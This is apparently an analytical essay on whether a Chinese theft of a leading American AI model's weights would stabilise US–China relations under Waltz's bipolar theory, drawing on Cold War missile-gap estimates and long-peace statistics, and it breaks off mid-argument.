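# Bipolar Stability Theory and a US–China AI Balance Leveled by Theft

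## The question and the background it needs

Bipolar stability theory in international relations holds that a world with two great powers is less prone to major war than a world with several. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, made the best-known case for it in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, and argued that each of two great powers knows whom to fear and can judge the other's strength. Other scholars have disputed the theory. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer thought several great powers were safer than two, William Wohlforth prefers a world with only one, and Dale Copeland argues that two become dangerous when the balance between them shifts.

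Artificial intelligence offers a new case for testing the theory. Suppose a laboratory in the United States trains a model months ahead of any other, able to find flaws in an enemy's software and speed up weapons research. Chinese intelligence officers get into the laboratory's network and copy the model. Some weeks later Chinese data centers are running it, and both states have the same best model. Would that make war between them less likely?

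The United States treats a lead in AI as worth protecting. It limits the sale of advanced chips to China, and a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses meant to keep Chinese companies from using large numbers of such chips in data centers abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, argues for going further so that the United States and its allies secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It warns that the alternative is a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. It worries mostly that in a close race laboratories would release models without testing them properly, and governments would be slow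 to regulate for fear of falling behind. Both could happen without making war between the two states more likely, or even while war became less likely.

The question here is whether the United States and China would go to war, which is narrower than whether the theft is lawful or would harm the United States. Relations between two powers can be stable in this sense and still be hostile. A structural theorist will call the Cold War stable because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a major war against each other, even though they spied on each other for four decades and armed opposite sides in other people's wars.

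### Anarchy, great powers and poles

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority stands above states, rather than chaos, so each state must provide for its own security. A company can sue a competitor that steals its designs, and if it wins, officers of the court can seize the competitor's property. A government has no comparable enforcer to turn to. In 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into American companies, but the officers stayed in China, out of reach of any American court. If Chinese intelligence copied an American laboratory's AI model, Washington could protest, impose sanctions, steal something in return or attack, but it could not call on a higher authority to take the copy back.

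A great power is a state whose combined capabilities put it in the top rank. These capabilities usually include population, territory, economic output, armed force and the competence of the government. The Soviet Union was a great power in 1970 even though its economy was much smaller than the American one and it lagged in many civilian technologies. Its size, army and nuclear arsenal together put it far ahead of every state except the United States.

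Theorists describe the whole system by counting its great powers, each of which they call a pole. Europe in 1914 was multipolar, with at least five: Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary. The Cold War world was bipolar, and the Soviet example shows that two poles need not be equal. Scholars disagree about whether China has already joined the United States in the top rank, partly because they weigh the items on the list differently.

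Structural realism is the theory that anarchy and the number of great powers explain much of how states behave. Earlier realists, Hans Morgenthau above all, had traced the struggle for power to human nature, but Waltz traced it to the position states are in. The two Cold War rivals had opposite ideologies and very different governments, yet both built enormous nuclear arsenals and gathered allies, and each treated the other's gains as its own losses. Structural realists explain this similar behavior by the rivals' similar positions, because each faced one rival able to destroy it and neither could appeal to a higher authority.

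This way of thinking is why a theory from 1979 can apply to a stolen computer file. A structural realist does not need to settle what Chinese leaders want. States cannot be sure of each other's intentions, so they watch each other's capabilities, and a state that sees its rival pull ahead will feel less safe whatever the rival promises. Something like this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of selected partners a model called Mythos Preview that could discover software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, whom Anthropic quotes, wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun". A structural realist would expect a worried state to try to copy the model.

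Structural realists disagree about what the worried state would do next. Waltz thought that most states want enough power to be secure, a position now called defensive realism. John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, thinks that great powers want as much power as they can get. Both hold that a world with two great powers is safer than one with several. But a follower of Waltz could see the theft as a state closing a dangerous gap, and would expect that state to be calmer afterwards. A follower of Mearsheimer would presumably expect it to use the stolen model to seek its own lead.

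### Model weights and compute

In the example, the intelligence officers copy a file of numbers called the model weights. A modern AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of these numbers, which are learned in training. Developers begin with more or less random values, feed the program a piece of text, and have it predict what comes next. They measure how wrong the prediction was and shift every number very slightly in the direction that would have made it less wrong. After enormous numbers of such corrections, the model can write software or answer physics questions, and nearly everything it has learned is in the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and large enough computers can run the model without repeating the training.

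Some developers give away their models' weights, and models released this way are called open-weight. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios's *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The parameter count is for practical purposes the number of weights, so at one byte each the weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive sold in ordinary shops. In November Moonshot put the weights of its newer flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, so that others could run the model on their own machines, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The leading American laboratories keep the weights of their best models on computers they control and sell access to the answers, so a Chinese agency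 that wanted one of those models would have to break in.

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies, gaining some of the stronger model's ability without obtaining its weights. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, published as *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes billions of tokens (fragments of words) drawn from American models over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. This is the nearest well-documented parallel to the imagined theft, though an imperfect one, since the companies are accused of taking answers rather than weights. Public reporting does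 not settle whether anyone has ever copied the weights of a leading American model, and a successful thief would have every reason to keep it secret.

The other half of the machinery is compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run a model. Even a stolen model occupies a large stock of chips for as long as it serves millions of people or an army uses it around the clock. Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months, but people familiar with its plans told The Business Times that the interval could stretch to a year or longer if it lost access to computing power overseas. China's own chipmakers are not close to being able to replace that supply. Anthropic cites an analysis of production plans by which Huawei would make only 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia, the American market leader, in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

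### The two countries' AI in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models are American. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17 by the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. In spring 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months, while CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, put that of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at about eight. The newest figures do not suggest that the gap has closed. In late October China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis (2026) index, against 58 for the leading American model at the time, and American releases in November have since raised the top score. Z.AI,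 another of the main Chinese developers, has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Public rankings also omit the stronger models that American laboratories have not released. The public knew about Mythos Preview, for example, which went only to chosen partners. An intelligence service would presumably try to steal a laboratory's best model, so a theft could bring China level with a model that appears on no ranking, and the jump could be larger than the published gap of a few months.

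### The argument in four steps

Put the theory and the imagined theft together, and an argument comes out that the theft would be good for peace. It is short.

1. Theft brings parity. Once China has a copy of the strongest American model, the two states are roughly equal in AI.
2. Parity makes a two-power balance. If AI counts for enough in national power, two states that are level with each other in AI and ahead of everyone else are the world's two poles.
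3. Two-power balances are clear and mutually deterring. Each side knows who its rival is and how strong, and each expects an attack to cost more than it could gain.
4. So theft stabilizes. By making the two states level, the theft lowers the chance of a war between them.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to Waltz. He did claim that two-power balances are clear, and others have developed that claim. The idea of mutual deterrence owes at least as much to the nuclear strategists of the Cold War, who asked what it takes for each of two enemies to be sure that the other could retaliate. Waltz died in 2013 and never had to consider a kind of power that can be stored on a hard drive, so everything here about AI and theft is an inference from this earlier work.

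The argument rests on three assumptions that nobody has yet established. The first is that copying one model makes a state equal in AI, although the state also needs chips to run the copy and people who can build the next model. The second is that equality in AI could lift a state into the top rank, although theorists judge that rank by a state's capabilities taken together. The third is that the Cold War stayed cold because there were two great powers, although both also had nuclear weapons, and there is a decent case that the weapons were the main reason.

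The word "brings" raises a less obvious difficulty. Waltz compared two settled arrangements, a world of two great powers and a world of several. A theft is a very quick change from one arrangement to another. Even if two equal states are safer than a leader and a follower, the weeks in which the leader discovers that its lead is gone, or the months before, when it fears losing that lead, might be more dangerous than either arrangement. A theft that nobody detects might cause no crisis, but the leader would still believe it was ahead, so the new balance could hardly deter it.

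None of this refutes the argument, but each of its claims needs to be tested separately, starting with the one Waltz actually made.

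## Waltz's case for two great powers, premise by premise

In the early 1960s many scholars thought a world with two great powers was more dangerous than one with several, because no third state was strong enough to mediate or join the weaker side. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had just brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Waltz argued the opposite in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964). He gave the argument its fullest form in chapter 8 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and restated it in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). Over those years he changed his term for what he was explaining.

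### Two senses of stability

At the start of Chapter 8, Waltz writes that he used "stability" too broadly in essays of 1964 and 1967. There the word meant both that a system lasts and that its great powers keep the peace and manage international affairs well. In 1979 he keeps only the first meaning. He now calls a system stable if it remains anarchic and the number of great powers does not change consequentially, meaning enough to make us expect different behavior from states. A fall from six great powers to five might not be consequential, but a fall from five to two would be.

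A system can be very stable by this definition and still be very bloody. Waltz estimates that the multipolar system lasted three centuries, until the Second World War. Sweden, Spain and the Netherlands dropped out of the top rank and others rose into it, but there were always several great powers. That period included the wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon, and both world wars. The two-power system was only three decades old when Waltz wrote, and he doubted it would last as long as the multipolar one. So a writer who cites the 1979 book to say that Waltz thought two-power worlds more stable is probably using the sense of "stable" that Waltz had just abandoned.

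The case for theft as a stabilizer concerns peacefulness. Proof that a Chinese–American balance would last for a century would not by itself be a reason to expect peace during it. Durability and peacefulness are connected in one way, since great wars often change the number of great powers. The Second World War began with about seven and ended with two.

Waltz's claim about peace is also a claim about how often wars happen. In 1988 he asks how a change of system affects "the expected frequency of war", and says that any given war has to be explained by its own situations, characters and interactions. He compares his theory to a theory of markets, which does not require a theory of the firm. An economist can expect prices to fall when more sellers enter a market without knowing which shop will cut its prices first. Similarly, even if Waltz is entirely right about two-power worlds, we could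 not infer from his theory that a particular theft in a particular year would pass without war, only that the odds of war would be lower.

### The five premises

Waltz does not number his premises, but the argument about peace comes apart fairly cleanly into five.

1. When there are only two great powers, who threatens whom is never in doubt.
2. Neither can leave the threat to a third state, because no third state is strong enough to meet it.
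3. Each balances the other mainly by building up its own strength, so the two misjudge their relative strength less often than rival coalitions do.
4. Several great powers tend to miscalculate and two tend to overreact, and miscalculation is worse.
5. A long rivalry between the same two states teaches both of them caution.

### A threat that no one else will meet

In a multipolar world, a foreign minister's decision about one rival depended on guesses about two or three others. In 1900, Britain had to choose which of its rivals to treat as enemies. France competed with it in Africa, Russia was pressing toward India, and Germany had begun to build a large navy. Britain and France had come close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, but within a decade of that crisis they were partners against Germany. Waltz cites Fashoda in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) for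 a different argument, about why democracies have avoided fighting each other, and asks how Britain and France could have fought "when Germany lurked in the background".

When there are only two great powers, neither has to guess who its enemy is. In 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, described the crisis over Czechoslovakia as a quarrel in a faraway country among people of whom the British knew nothing. Waltz says Harry Truman could not have spoken that way about Korea when the North invaded the South in June 1950. Korea had counted for little in American planning until then, but the Soviet Union backed the North, and a Soviet gain looked like an American loss. Truman sent air and naval forces within days. Waltz expects that, in general, two great powers will respond promptly to events that a larger group might ignore.

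The example also shows a limit of the premise. The invasion went ahead with Stalin's approval, even though nobody in Moscow doubted who the main enemy was. Stalin still had to estimate whether the Americans would fight for South Korea.

The second premise, that no one else can be left to do the work of resisting a threat, comes from the 1930s. As Germany grew stronger, Waltz writes in the 1979 book, some British and French leaders could hope that if their countries stood aside, Germany and the Soviet Union would hold each other in check or fight to the finish. Stalin made a similar bet when he signed his pact with Hitler in August 1939. Scholars now call this buck-passing. It was reasonable to try, since other states really were able to take on Germany, but it meant that for several years none did. In the 1988 article Waltz notes that both Hitler and Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German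 chancellor in 1914, went to war thinking, "or desperately" hoping, that their possible opponents would fail to unite.

After 1945 neither Washington nor Moscow could leave a third power to counter the other, so in Waltz's account each responded to the other's moves. Communist guerrillas fought in Greece, and Truman promised aid to governments resisting them. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, and the United States answered with the Marshall Plan and the Atlantic alliance. The plan to create a West German state led to the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Waltz thinks that where interests conflict, an absence of crises would be more worrying than their presence, because a crisis happens when one state resists a change that another is trying to make.

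### Balancing without allies

A state can match a rival by finding allies or by building up its own strength. Waltz calls the second method internal balancing and uses it to argue that two powers can judge each other's strength better than several can.

Waltz uses the outbreak of war in 1914 to show the problem with relying on allies. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy stood on one side, and France, Russia and Britain on the other. The members of each group were roughly equal, so each badly needed the others. If Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow, because losing its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Russia could not stand by while Germany beat France. Any member could drag its partners into a war, and none could hold the others back. In a crisis, Waltz says, the weaker or more adventurous partner is likely to set the policy of its whole side.

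Waltz then turns to the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalized the canal, Britain and France, in league with Israel, attacked without consulting Washington. They hoped to present their ally with an accomplished fact, much as Austria-Hungary had in 1914. The United States refused to support them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain, which halted the operation within two days of landing its first paratroops. The Americans could do this with little risk to their own security because Britain and France depended on them far more than they depended on Britain and France. Germany in 1914 relied too heavily on Austria-Hungary to treat it the same way. Waltz concludes that the leaders in a two-power world are free to change their strategy because their partners have nowhere else to go, whereas states that can change partners freely have to shape their strategy to please the partners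 they have.

This makes relative power easier to measure when there are only two great powers. A state that relies on a coalition has to estimate how strong each member is, whether each will join the fight, and how well they will fight together, and it has to do the same for the opposing coalition. A state that relies on itself has to estimate only one rival. Waltz wrote in 2000 that uncertainties about the comparative capabilities of states "multiply as numbers grow". Two great powers can line up against each other in only one way, whereas five can form two opposing sides in 90 ways if any of them may stay neutral. To judge whether it would win, each of the five has to consider many of these alignments.

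Waltz concluded in 1979 that states are less likely to misjudge their own strength relative to a rival's than to misjudge the strength and reliability of coalitions. Because this claim is only comparative, it would hold even if two rivals badly misjudged each other, provided that several rivals would have done worse.

The argument also depends on both powers being self-sufficient, which is only partly true in AI. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American laboratories use, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on them. If the United States lost access to either, its AI industry would be in trouble within a year or two. American officials can still put pressure on smaller partners, as Eisenhower did on Britain, but they could hardly be as calm about a change in Taiwan's position as Waltz thought a president could be about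 a quarrel with allies. In AI, the American position looks more like Germany's in 1914 than Waltz's model of a superpower would suggest.

### Miscalculation and overreaction

Waltz admits that powers in a two-power world are apt to overreact, because each sees every event as a gain or a loss against the other. But he considers miscalculation "the greater evil". When powers miscalculate, as Britain and France did over Hitler, they let events unfold until the whole balance is in danger, and then they have to fight a large war to restore it. Powers that overreact waste money on weapons they do not need and may fight some limited wars.

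This is persuasive for the 1930s, but overreaction can do more harm than Waltz's wording suggests. The Korean War was limited by his standard, yet it killed more than two million people by most estimates. American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in it for more than two and a half years, but it did not count as a war between great powers because China was not yet one. If the United States and China were the two poles today, the same war between them would be the kind the theory is supposed to make rare. Waltz could tolerate limited wars because he assumed that the two great powers would not fight each other directly.

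Waltz's ranking also leaves out overreaction against the rival itself. In his examples, overreaction harms third countries or taxpayers. If a government discovered a theft and wrecked the data centers running the stolen model, the comparison with the 1930s would not cover that overreaction.

Because Waltz thinks two-power rivalry corrects its own mistakes, his last premise is that the rivals learn restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union, he writes, were "isolationist by tradition, untutored in the ways of international politics", and famous for acting on impulse. Yet they became wary and forbearing, "not always and everywhere, but always in crucial cases". He argues that the rewards for a measured response and the penalties for recklessness are plainest when two states overshadow all the rest. In his 1979 book, he adds that tension between two such powers is high because each can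 do the other so much harm, but they are also under strong pressure to moderate because they have no third party to appeal to. They also keep meeting the same opponent. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments installed a direct communications line between Moscow and Washington, which neither had thought necessary during fifteen years of earlier quarrels.

The two sides took those fifteen years to learn the lesson, and they might have destroyed each other first. China and the United States can study the Soviet–American record, and they have dealt with each other for decades. But nobody has yet been through a crisis over a stolen AI model. If learning comes from repeated encounters of one kind, the two countries would have the least experience to draw on in the first such crisis.

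In the 1988 article Waltz adds a reason for calm largely separate from learning. Great powers in a two-power world tend to be very large, and large states do less of their business abroad. The Americans and the Soviets hardly traded with each other, so they had fewer occasions for dispute and could leave each other alone if they wished. Many economists and liberal theorists would object that trade makes peace more likely. The United States and China do not fit Waltz's argument, because they exchange goods worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Chinese AI companies want American chips, and American companies need minerals refined in China, so each government can hurt the other by refusing an export license.

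### Three claims inside "clarity"

Summaries of Waltz often say that bipolarity brings clarity, as though this were one thing. The premises contain three claims about what a great power knows:

- who the threat is;
- who has to answer it;
- how strong the rival is.

In his 1988 article, Waltz summarizes two-power politics as "Self-dependence of parties, clarity of dangers, certainty about who has to face them", which covers the first two claims. The third appears in the 1979 book's passage on internal balancing, where Waltz supports it by arguing that one rival is easier to measure than a coalition.

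A state can know any of these things without knowing the others. By the autumn of 1938 the British government had little doubt that Germany was the danger, but it still greatly overestimated what the German air force could do to London, and this fear weighed on Chamberlain when he gave way at Munich. In 1935 the larger problem had been deciding who would act. The powers in the 1930s failed at all three, which is perhaps why it is easy to treat them as one problem.

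The separation matters for the argument about theft because the first two kinds of knowledge depend on the number of great powers, not on whether they are equal. A United States six months ahead of China in AI knows as well as one level with China which country it should worry about, and that neither Japan nor Germany will deal with the problem for it. If China and the United States are already the two poles, a theft adds nothing to this knowledge. Waltz's case does not need them to be level either, since he claimed every advantage of a two-power world for the Americans and Soviets, who were unequal.

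Knowledge of strength is therefore the only part of clarity that a theft could plausibly improve. But an undetected theft would make American estimates worse. Washington would still have only one rival to watch, which is Waltz's reason for expecting good estimates, but this would not help it estimate Chinese strength.

### Rankings that change slowly

Most of this argument assumes that national rankings change slowly. Waltz states this assumption in a different part of chapter 8, where he asks how long the two-power world will last. Leaving war aside, he says, the economic and other foundations of power grow at rates that differ too little and too unsteadily among major countries to alter the rankings except over a long time. He points out that the main opponents in the Napoleonic Wars were also the main initial participants in the First World War a century later, with Prussia having grown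 into Germany. France and Germany each lost one of these wars outright but remained great powers.

Compound growth supports Waltz's point for economies. If one country has half the output of another and grows at 5% a year while the larger one grows at 2%, the smaller country will need about 24 years to catch up. That difference in growth rates is wide by historical standards.

Slow change supports the argument about peace in several ways. An intelligence service's estimate of the rival stays useful for years. A state that is falling behind has time to balance internally by building. The same two states also face each other long enough to develop caution. Without slow change, the premises about measurement and learning are weaker, even if there are still exactly two great powers.

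The Soviet collapse counts against the assumption in one respect. Waltz wrote in 1988 that the Cold War would last as long as the structure it was rooted in, and the Soviet Union dissolved three years later. Lebow (1994), in *The Long Peace, the End of the Cold War, and the Failure of Realism*, complained that realists could explain the Soviet retreat only after the fact. The Soviet Union had dropped out of the top rank without losing a great war, and faster than any of the examples Waltz lists. But its economy had already been declining for a couple of decades, so the foundations of power moved about as slowly as he said they would, and the political collapse came quickly.

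A stolen model could bring a faster change than either, which creates a problem for the theft argument. If AI is only a modest part of national power, the overall ranking hardly moves and Waltz's assumption holds, but the theft does little to create the balance that is supposed to keep the peace. If AI is so large a part of national power that copying a model lifts a state to the top, rankings can change in weeks, and Waltz's reasons for expecting good measurement and learned caution no longer apply. There may be a middle ground in which China is already close to the top rank for other reasons and AI counts for enough that the theft completes the balance.

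### Nuclear weapons as a separate cause

Waltz also attributed the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union to nuclear weapons, and he kept this explanation separate from bipolarity. His theory distinguishes structural causes, which are anarchy and the number of great powers, from what he calls unit-level causes, which include everything about particular states, such as their governments, economies and weapons. He therefore treated bipolarity as a structural cause of peace and nuclear weapons as a unit-level cause.

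In his 1979 book, Waltz attributes the peace mostly to bipolarity and plays down the idea that a new world began at Hiroshima. By 1988 he gives nuclear weapons much more of the credit. He finds it hard to believe that bipolarity alone accounts for the long peace, because the two sides distrusted each other so deeply that one of their crises would probably have led to war in earlier times. He says that the chance of major war among nuclear-armed states "approaches zero", and that in this case a change at the unit level has dramatically reduced the effect of the structure.

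Waltz argues that nuclear weapons would deter in much the same way in a world with five great powers, as long as each could strike back after an attack. He therefore has two explanations for the same forty years of peace, bipolarity and nuclear weapons, and either might be enough. A world could stop being bipolar and remain at peace, or remain bipolar and go to war.

The two causes work through different kinds of knowledge. When states have only conventional weapons, Waltz writes, a country can sensibly attack if it thinks success is probable, so it matters a great deal whether it has measured its rival correctly. It cannot sensibly attack a nuclear-armed state unless success is assured, and the possibility of retaliation is enough to stop it. "Uncertainty of response, not certainty, is required for deterrence", he says. Good estimates of relative strength are important to the case for two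 great powers, but they matter far less against a nuclear-armed state because Waltz regards nuclear weapons as absolute, meaning that past a certain number, having more of them makes no difference.

By Waltz's definitions, a stolen AI model would count as a unit-level change. In 2000 he wrote that big changes in communication, transport and the means of fighting happen at the unit level, and that the arrival of nuclear weapons was the greatest such change in modern history, perhaps in all of history. He reserved the structural level for changes in the number of great powers. A model that finds flaws in software and speeds up weapons research changes the means of fighting. If China were already one of two poles, stealing such a model would leave the structure as it was. Waltz's arguments about Suez and 1914 would then give no reason to think the theft had made the world safer. Anyone who thought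 so would need an argument about the technology itself, as Waltz needed one about the bomb.

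## Whether the Cold War bears the argument out

If two great powers judge each other's strength well, the Cold War should show it, because Waltz drew most of his evidence about two-power worlds from that period. Late in the Cold War, each side knew the other's arsenal in some detail. Early on, however, American intelligence overestimated the most important Soviet weapon many times over, even though the United States had only one serious rival to study.

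### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States. According to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, American officials had known that a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of the year. The public had not, and politicians and newspapers began to charge that the country had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles, a shortfall they called the "missile gap".

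Analysts had little direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had. U-2 spy planes had photographed only strips of a very large country, and foreigners could not travel near the likely sites. So the analysts based their estimates largely on how many missiles Soviet industry could build and deploy if it hurried. On technical questions, they assumed that Soviet engineers could do roughly what American engineers could. In an estimate from the years 1958 to 1960, which the US State Department has published as *National Intelligence Estimate*, they admitted that their figures for missile accuracy relied considerably on "general state of the art and US analogy".

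The table shows American analysts' estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have, or did have, in 1961.

| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| 1959 edition of the annual estimate | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961, majority view | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | about 50 |
| Actual number, as historians now reckon it | about half a dozen |

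The September figures come from a top-secret estimate that the US State Department has since published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then the analysts had much better photographs. Corona, the first successful American photographic satellite program, ran from August 1960 to May 1972, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. Censors have removed the lines that identify the September estimate's new evidence, but the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* credits aerial and satellite photography with correcting the error. The analysts judged that they now had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many places they had suspected turned out to have none. They also found possible complexes near Kostroma and Yoshkar-Ola, which they had not suspected.

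A small group of military and intelligence officers had come close to the truth in April 1960, when they told the director of the CIA, Allen Dulles, that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam. The official figure came down only part of the way, probably because nobody had searched the country properly, so failing to find missiles did not prove that there were none. Even after the September photographs, the Air Force's intelligence chief expected about 250 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the majority expected 75 to 125. The Air Force ran the American ICBM program, and a large Soviet force strengthened the case for its budget.

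The two governments did much based on the wrong figures. Eisenhower sent U-2s to look for the missiles. The Soviets shot one down on May 1, 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. After Sputnik, the United States arranged to station shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election, and in the spring of 1961 he asked Congress to speed up the building of missiles and missile submarines. The build-up continued after the gap had vanished, and by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand ICBMs.

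Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, knew how few missiles he had and encouraged the Americans to believe he had many more. He boasted that Soviet factories were making rockets like sausages. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, and in June 1961 he renewed the demand. The June estimate remained Kennedy's official view through that summer, including when the Berlin Wall went up in August. In October his deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by attacking first, which ended the bluff.

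A year later Khrushchev shipped medium-range missiles to Cuba. The September estimate had put the number of Soviet launchers for missiles of this class at 250 to 300. From Soviet territory these missiles could hit Western Europe but not North America, while from Cuba they could reach Washington. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to make up for his shortage of ICBMs and how much he wanted to protect Fidel Castro, but the shortage was part of the background to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

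Waltz's premise survives this episode in a weaker form, because it was only comparative and the Americans did not have to wonder whether an ally of Moscow would join in. Their mistake also led mostly to overspending, which Waltz considered the lesser evil. But the forecast for mid-1961 was more than twenty times too high. The British overestimated the German air force when there were about seven great powers, so counting weapons inside a closed country seems to have been hard in both bipolar and multipolar worlds.

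### Satellites and the long peace

The American historian John Lewis Gaddis gave the period its usual name in his 1986 article "The Long Peace", republished the next year in a book of the same title. He asked why two states with opposed ideologies and enormous arsenals had gone four decades without fighting each other. Part of his answer was structural and close to Waltz's. He thought bipolarity encouraged "a sense of caution and restraint" (quoted from the book by E-International Relations) and, like Waltz, thought it fortunate that the two economies hardly depended on each other.

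The rest of Gaddis's answer concerned what the two sides had built and how they behaved. Nuclear weapons made it hard for any leader to feel the optimism with which governments had gone into earlier wars, and gave both sides a reason to moderate their ideological aims. Reconnaissance satellites let each government assess the other's forces "to a degree that is totally unprecedented" among great powers. Both countries developed ways of destroying satellites but left each other's alone, and Gaddis considered this custom almost as important as the nuclear weapons themselves. Muszyński-Sulima (2023) agrees in *Cold War in Space* that satellites ended the lack of intelligence that had characterized the early Cold War.

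Gaddis listed bipolarity and reconnaissance side by side, and the missile gap helps to separate their effects. Between June and September 1961, the American estimate of Soviet strength fell by about three-quarters because analysts had new photographs, while the number of great powers stayed at two. So the clarity about strength that Waltz credited to bipolarity may have come mostly from reconnaissance.

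There is some evidence that satellites make a difference to other pairs of states too. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) found that between 1950 and 2010, a pair of countries was significantly less likely to get into a dispute with heavy casualties if either had reconnaissance satellites, and least likely if both did. They point out that a satellite keeps working when its target knows about it, whereas most spying fails once the other side discovers it. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they attribute the effect mainly to the difficulty of preparing a surprise attack under observation. Their result probably overstates the effect of satellites, because the countries that owned them were few and mostly rich, and several had nuclear weapons, so they had other reasons to avoid a costly fight.

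A defender of Waltz can reply that bipolarity made the satellites more useful. Each superpower could point most of its cameras at one country, and only two governments had to agree to leave the satellites alone. They wrote this custom into the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which each promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking compliance. Five rivals would have needed ten such agreements, one for each pair. The argument is reasonable, and it suggests that two powers with good instruments might measure each other better than five equally equipped powers. But between 1957 and 1961, bipolarity without those instruments was not enough to produce good estimates. If that is right, a world with two leading AI powers would not automatically give either one a good estimate of the other, especially because satellites cannot photograph model weights.

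### One case, with nuclear weapons in it

Testing Waltz's theory properly would require several two-power systems, some with nuclear weapons and some without, but the modern world has produced only one. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, a few weeks before the Second World War ended, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. The world may have been bipolar during the four years when only the United States had the bomb, but it was never bipolar when neither power had it.

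The years since 1991 offer the opposite comparison, because nuclear weapons remained after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States, Russia and China have not fought one another directly in those 35 years. So bipolarity does not seem to have been necessary for peace among nuclear-armed great powers, though it might still have helped. Wohlforth would credit the later peace to American preponderance, but that explanation does not help the case for theft, because theft would reduce that preponderance.

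Scholars do not even agree that the long peace was unusual. Jack Levy, a political scientist, calculated from the record of the previous five centuries that the chance of 44 years without a war among the great powers was about 0.005, or one in 200. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, reached a very different result by looking at pairs of states. They took every pair of major powers since 1816 and found 2,660 years in which both members of a pair were major powers and at peace with each other. Slightly more than 30% of those years began a run of at least 42 years without a war between the two, which is the length of the Cold War as they date it. (Their total contains a slip, because it credits Britain and Japan with forty such runs in the ten years after 1991. Without it, the share drops only from 33% to just under 32%.)

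Levy asked how likely it was that no great power would fight any other, while Siverson and Ward asked how likely it was that one particular pair would stay at peace. Many of their peaceful pairs were friends, such as the United States and Britain for most of the twentieth century, so their peace is not surprising. Siverson and Ward answer that Britain and France were at peace from 1816 to 1940 despite two arms races and a fear of invasion serious enough that the British built many coastal forts. That is a fair example, but one very long peace like this adds dozens of overlapping runs to the total.

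Their figures also depend heavily on whether China was a great power in 1950. The Correlates of War project, the most widely used collection of data on wars, classifies it as one, so the Korean War counts as a major-power war. Because the United States, Britain and France all fought China in it, the war adds 99 months of fighting between pairs of major powers to the years after 1947. The count for 1816 to 1913, when Europe had five or more great powers, is only 78 months. If China was not yet a great power, as Waltz's account requires, the 99 months drop to zero.

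Siverson and Ward mainly object to treating the Cold War as a unique event, because that makes it "an N of exactly 1", a sample from which nobody can generalize. The same objection applies to using the Cold War to predict relations between China and the United States.

### What the longer record shows

Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, objected that Waltz had compared the Cold War only with the systems before the two world wars. He studied Europe between 1495 and 1559, when nobody had nuclear weapons. He counted the system as multipolar until 1521 and bipolar after that, when Charles V ruled Spain, Austria and the Low Countries together. Wars were about as frequent in both periods. Hopf attributed this to the balance between offense and defense, which did not change much. He defined that balance as the state of military technology, how much conquered territory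 added to the conqueror's strength, and what leaders believed about the advantages of attacking.

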